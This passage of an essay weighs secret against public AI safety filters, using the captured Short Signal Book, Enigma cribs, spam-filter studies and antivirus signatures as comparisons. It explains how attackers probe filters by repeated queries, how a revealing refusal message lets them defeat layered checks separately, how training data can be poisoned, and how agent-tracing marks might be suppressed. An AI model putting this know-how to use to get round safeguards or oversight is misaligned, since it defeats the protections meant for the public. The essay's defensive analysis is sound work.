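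Private access for trusted testers can work better than publication, as the two-searcher example shows. Suppose the owner of the closed system lets well-meaning searchers examine it for free, while malicious ones still have to pay 2. If both searchers again follow the same strategy, well-meaning ones now choose the closed system five times in eight. Malicious ones all choose the open system, where they have the same chance of winning and pay nothing. The chance that a malicious searcher is first to find the closed system's flaw falls from 36 per cent to zero, compared with 20 per cent if the owner had opened it to everyone. However, the chance that a malicious searcher is first to find the open system's flaw rises from zero to 30 per cent.

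The advantage disappears if the company can't tell honest testers from malicious ones. A malicious person who passes the vetting gets the same access, and an honest tester may lose or leak what the company shared. The company also has to choose testers who will search thoroughly and be free to report what they find. Hall and colleagues note that even some bug bounties have terms that prohibit the access researchers need. The European Commission's code addresses part of this problem by defining independent evaluators as people who don't depend on the company financially and whose conclusions it doesn't control. When a company includes their reports in what it sends to the AI Office, the evaluators are still to decide whether to publish their findings.

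## Where the naval comparison holds and where it fails

Kerckhoffs distrusted secret tables and dictionaries because so many people in an army had to carry them. An AI company that runs a filter on its own servers doesn't have to give anyone a copy, so this objection applies to it only weakly. The Short Signal Book and an undisclosed filter differ in other ways too:

| | Short Signal Book | Undisclosed filter on a company's servers |
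|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | Every U-boat and the stations that decoded its signals | The developer |
| What it does | Carries meaning between people on the same side | Sorts requests from strangers |
| Who can test it | Outsiders only rarely, and at great cost | Any user |
| What a leak gives an adversary | The meaning of every short signal, once the Enigma layer is off | A better chance with particular requests |
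| How long a replacement takes | Probably months, since every boat needs a new copy | Hours to weeks |
| Whether it works once known | It still shortens messages | A word list mostly fails, but a good classifier may hold |

A secret is harder to keep when there are many copies of it. If 200 boats each have a 0.5 per cent chance of losing the book to the enemy in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, and one loss is enough to expose the book. A company faces a similar risk only if it puts its filter on customers' machines, as GitHub did with its list of 1,170 words.

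### Honest strangers

Unlike the German navy, which didn't need outsiders to understand its codebook, a filter has to let most strangers through, and secrecy can make this harder. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using the example of a bank that scores loan applicants. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by holding several credit cards, so a careful bank allows for this when it sets its pass mark.

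Suppose everyone with a true score of 50 or more will repay, and anyone can add up to 10 points with such tricks. A bank that publishes a pass mark of 60 makes no mistakes, because everyone at 50 or above can reach it and nobody below 50 can. Now suppose the bank hides the mark and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 58. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores to 58 and stop, while those between 58 and 60 do nothing. The bank refuses them all, so an error of 2 points loses it every good customer between 50 and 60. If applicants had guessed 62, it would have lost only those between 50 and 52.

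Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". It can be negative, which means the bank makes fewer errors by hiding its rule, but they found that it can also be large. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy could do the most harm to applicants with few social connections, because they have fewer results to learn from.

When a chatbot refuses a chemist's harmless question, the chemist is in a similar position, and could rephrase the question more easily if the rule were public. But the bank in the example knows how far applicants can raise their scores, whereas nobody knows how far an attacker can disguise a question about weapons, so the developer of a weapons filter can't simply set the threshold to allow for disguised questions.

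### Testing a secret from outside

The British couldn't type messages into a German Enigma, but they could sometimes get the Germans to encipher predictable text. According to Erskine, the Royal Air Force laid mines in sea lanes so that the Germans would have to announce when they had cleared them. The Germans often sent these announcements both on the Enigma and in a dockyard cipher that Bletchley Park could read, which gave the codebreakers a crib, the likely plaintext of an Enigma message. The British called this "gardening". Each attempt required an air operation, whereas a chatbot user can type a sentence and see within seconds whether the filter blocks it.

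Secrecy helps a defender more when the attacker gets only one try. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a model misclassifies them. The attacker prepares each image on a stand-in model and submits it to the real one only once. In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, attackers generally did better when the stand-in and the target either both had defences against such images or both lacked them.

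Attacks built with undefended stand-ins reduced the accuracy of undefended small-image classifiers by about 49 percentage points more than attacks built with the best defended stand-in. Against defended classifiers, even the least effective defended stand-in reduced accuracy by about 5 points more than the undefended ones. An owner could therefore gain by hiding whether a model had any defence. Chatbot users can usually tell from a refusal that a defence exists, so the result is better evidence for limiting the number of tests than for hiding that a filter exists.

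### What a loss exposes, and who hears of it

A captured codebook can expose old messages. The Allies kept intercepted messages and read some of them two years later, so a new edition couldn't protect what boats had already sent. A filter has no such backlog, because blocked requests were never answered. Replacing the filter can stop a jailbreak from working again, but the company can't take back answers people have already obtained.

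The British also worked hard to hide their successes. The Admiralty told its ships to keep any capture secret, by sinking the captured vessel if necessary. In 1942, when Bletchley couldn't read the Atlantic U-boats' cipher, the British apparently decided against a special raid to capture its papers. Erskine explains that after such a raid they might have lost the ability to read the main naval cipher, which they could still read. Some people who break AI filters, by contrast, post the jailbreak online or claim a bounty, so the company may learn of the weakness from them.

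### Word lists, keys and classifiers

A word list is the filter most like the codebook, because anyone who obtains a copy can read all of it. But a list is harder to replace with something unrelated. The navy could have given every phrase in a new edition a random group of letters, because a code works as long as both sides use the same book. A new word list would still have to contain the words that people actually use.

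Some AI safeguards have a changeable setting that works like a key. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an AI agent back to its owner. The scheme randomly picks properties, such as a meaning or a style, from a larger set and marks some of the agent's interactions with them. The company providing the model then looks for sessions containing enough of these properties. An adversary may know the whole set, but not which properties the scheme picked.

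Suppose the draw selects 10 of 100 properties, and any six of those are enough for a match. There are about 17 trillion possible draws. To escape, the adversary has to suppress at least five of the ten. Someone who suppresses 20 of the 100 at random has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so. If the draw leaks, the company can make a new, independent one because the defender chooses the marks, whereas a filter's owner can't choose what people will ask.

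A trained classifier differs from both the codebook and the key. Reading a codebook reveals its contents, but reading a classifier's weights doesn't show what will get past it. The owner also can't replace the weights with random ones, as with a key, because they have to fit the training examples. The most useful secret about a classifier is where it makes mistakes, and its owner usually doesn't know this, whereas the German navy knew everything in the Short Signal Book.

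The closest naval parallel is probably the habits of the clerks who drew up the Enigma key lists. American analysts had identified four of these habits by November 1943, according to Crypto Cellar Research. One was that the clerks used every rotor once in the slowest position before repeating any there. The clerks had never written this rule down, so nobody had to capture it. The analysts found it by studying the results, much as an attacker finds a classifier's weaknesses by studying its outputs.

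### The book was never the main secrecy device

The Germans relied on the Enigma for secrecy, so the capture of the Short Signal Book may seem a poor example of a secret rule failing. The book still kept messages short after its capture, and the capture did harm by helping the British attack the Enigma.

The evidence supports this objection. Erskine thinks that without the two books from U-559, Bletchley couldn't have broken the Atlantic U-boats' cipher before four-rotor bombes arrived in June 1943, "if then". The layers were also less independent than they looked. U-boats sent both convoy sightings and weather reports with the fourth rotor in its neutral position, so the messages for which the British had a codebook also had weaker encryption.

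American analysts thought much less of captures. They reported that the Allies drew little comfort from capture or betrayal compared with the "immense assistance" of poor German cryptography. The disagreement may be partly about timing. By mid-November 1943 the US Navy was running 50 bombes, and since September the Allies had generally been breaking the Atlantic cipher within a day. With so many machines, they could test many more guesses. In 1942 the British had few bombes and no cribs for this cipher, so a codebook was far more valuable to them. A leak in one layer helps an attacker most when they cannot break the next layer without it.

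An AI filter with several checks can fail in a similar way. Suppose a request must pass one check on its wording and another on its format, and that 1% of wordings and 1% of formats pass. If the two are independent and the attacker sees only the final verdict, finding a request that passes both takes about 10,000 random attempts on average. If the refusal message also shows which check blocked the request, the attacker can find a passing wording and a passing format separately, in about 200 attempts altogether. Neither check has become weaker, and the filter's developers may have thought the extra detail in the message was harmless.

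The objection is therefore right, and the capture is a precedent mainly for leaks between layers. The disguised positions are a better naval example of a secret rule, because the navy introduced them purely for concealment, but much less evidence survives about how well they worked.

### Spam filters

Email filters are closer to AI filters than a naval codebook is in two respects: they sort messages from strangers, and any stranger can test them. Early filters that learned from examples worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this contest as a game.

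The filter is linear, and the spammer knows how many points it gives each word. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that will get the message through, since a heavily altered advertisement sells less, and gives up if those changes would cost more than getting through is worth. In the main experiments, this limit allowed up to 20 changed or added words.

Dalvi and colleagues used mail from a linguistics discussion list, including 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

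The researchers then built a filter that took the spammer's strategy into account. For each message, it calculated which spam messages the spammer would have changed into that message, and how likely those originals were. An advertisement with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter now looked suspicious. The new filter missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms.

The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It assumed that spammers would nearly always disguise their advertisements, so it treated a message that looked like undisguised spam as probably genuine. But this improvement depended on secrecy, because the spammer in the experiment knew the old filter and did not know it had been replaced. A spammer who knew about the new filter could have sent the original advertisement undisguised, and the filter would often have let it through.

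When the researchers let the game continue, the version with added words never stabilized. The spammer added words that the filter treated as innocent, then stopped using them once retraining had made them look suspicious. The next retraining made the words look innocent again and the spammer went back to them, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues retrained only on the latest round, so a developer could probably prevent this cycle by keeping old attacks in the training examples.

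Judging by the codebook, a secret fails on the day someone takes a copy. Dalvi and colleagues' results suggest that a filter can stop working because people adapt to it, and that an old trick can work again after an update. This second pattern fits trained classifiers much better.

The model assumes that the spammer knows everything. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic, so they studied how much an outsider can learn from tests. For a designer, however, the assumption can be a sensible precaution. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models a developer who trains the filter first and an adversary who responds after observing it. The aim is a filter that resists people who have studied it, which is close to what Kerckhoffs wanted from a cipher.

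Attackers can also corrupt a spam filter through its training data, a danger with no counterpart in the naval case. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an adversary who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused attack could make it block particular messages the victim wanted. The British could read the Short Signal Book but couldn't add entries to the next edition. A company that retrains its filter on jailbreaks from customers and online forums gives outsiders some influence over the next version, so it has to check those examples.

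Spam filters and weapons filters differ greatly in which mistakes matter most, though. Dalvi and colleagues penalized blocking a legitimate message 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as letting spam through. For a filter that blocks help with weapons, a single dangerous answer could matter more than many unnecessary refusals. A spam filter succeeds if it returns to its earlier average performance after each round of attacks, but that might not be good enough for a weapons filter.

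### Antivirus signatures

Antivirus programs look for signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files. ClamAV, an open-source scanner from Cisco, detects millions of malicious programs and openly distributes its signatures, most of which are text. *CVD format* (Kojm, 2004) describes a main database, a smaller one for daily updates, and a tool that lets anyone unpack both.

Someone writing a virus can test it privately against a scanner and alter it until the scanner no longer recognises it. Old signatures are still useful, though, because copies of earlier viruses remain in circulation and most can't change in response to a new signature. The scanner keeps catching them even though the people who wrote them know exactly how it does so.

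According to ClamAV, its official database usually doesn't change until at least 48 hours after someone submits a new sample. Suppose a virus circulates for 100 days and someone submits it on the third day. ClamAV will miss it for about five days and can catch it for the other 95. In the exposure formula, the exposed period begins when a secret leaks. With signatures, each new virus has its own exposed period, which begins when the virus appears and ends when the update arrives.

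ClamAV does depend on one secret, the key its developers use to digitally sign its databases. The signature lets the scanner reject a database that an outsider has altered, but it doesn't hide the contents. This is much closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than a secret word list is. But the key protects only against tampering, so a virus writer can avoid detection without it.

Antivirus practice suggests that public rules can remain useful if their owner keeps adding to them. The comparison works best for filters that look for known items, such as those that use lists of known images or text patterns that match known jailbreaks. Like antivirus signatures, such patterns are weak against variants, as Peng and colleagues found.

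The comparison works less well when a filter is meant to restrain its user. People who install ClamAV want it to catch viruses, so they have a reason to accept its updates and send in files it missed. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot has no such reason to report it, so AI companies have to offer bounties for information that antivirus developers often get free from their users. A virus also has to spread to do much damage, which gives other people a chance to notice it, whereas one person can use a jailbreak once and never tell anyone.
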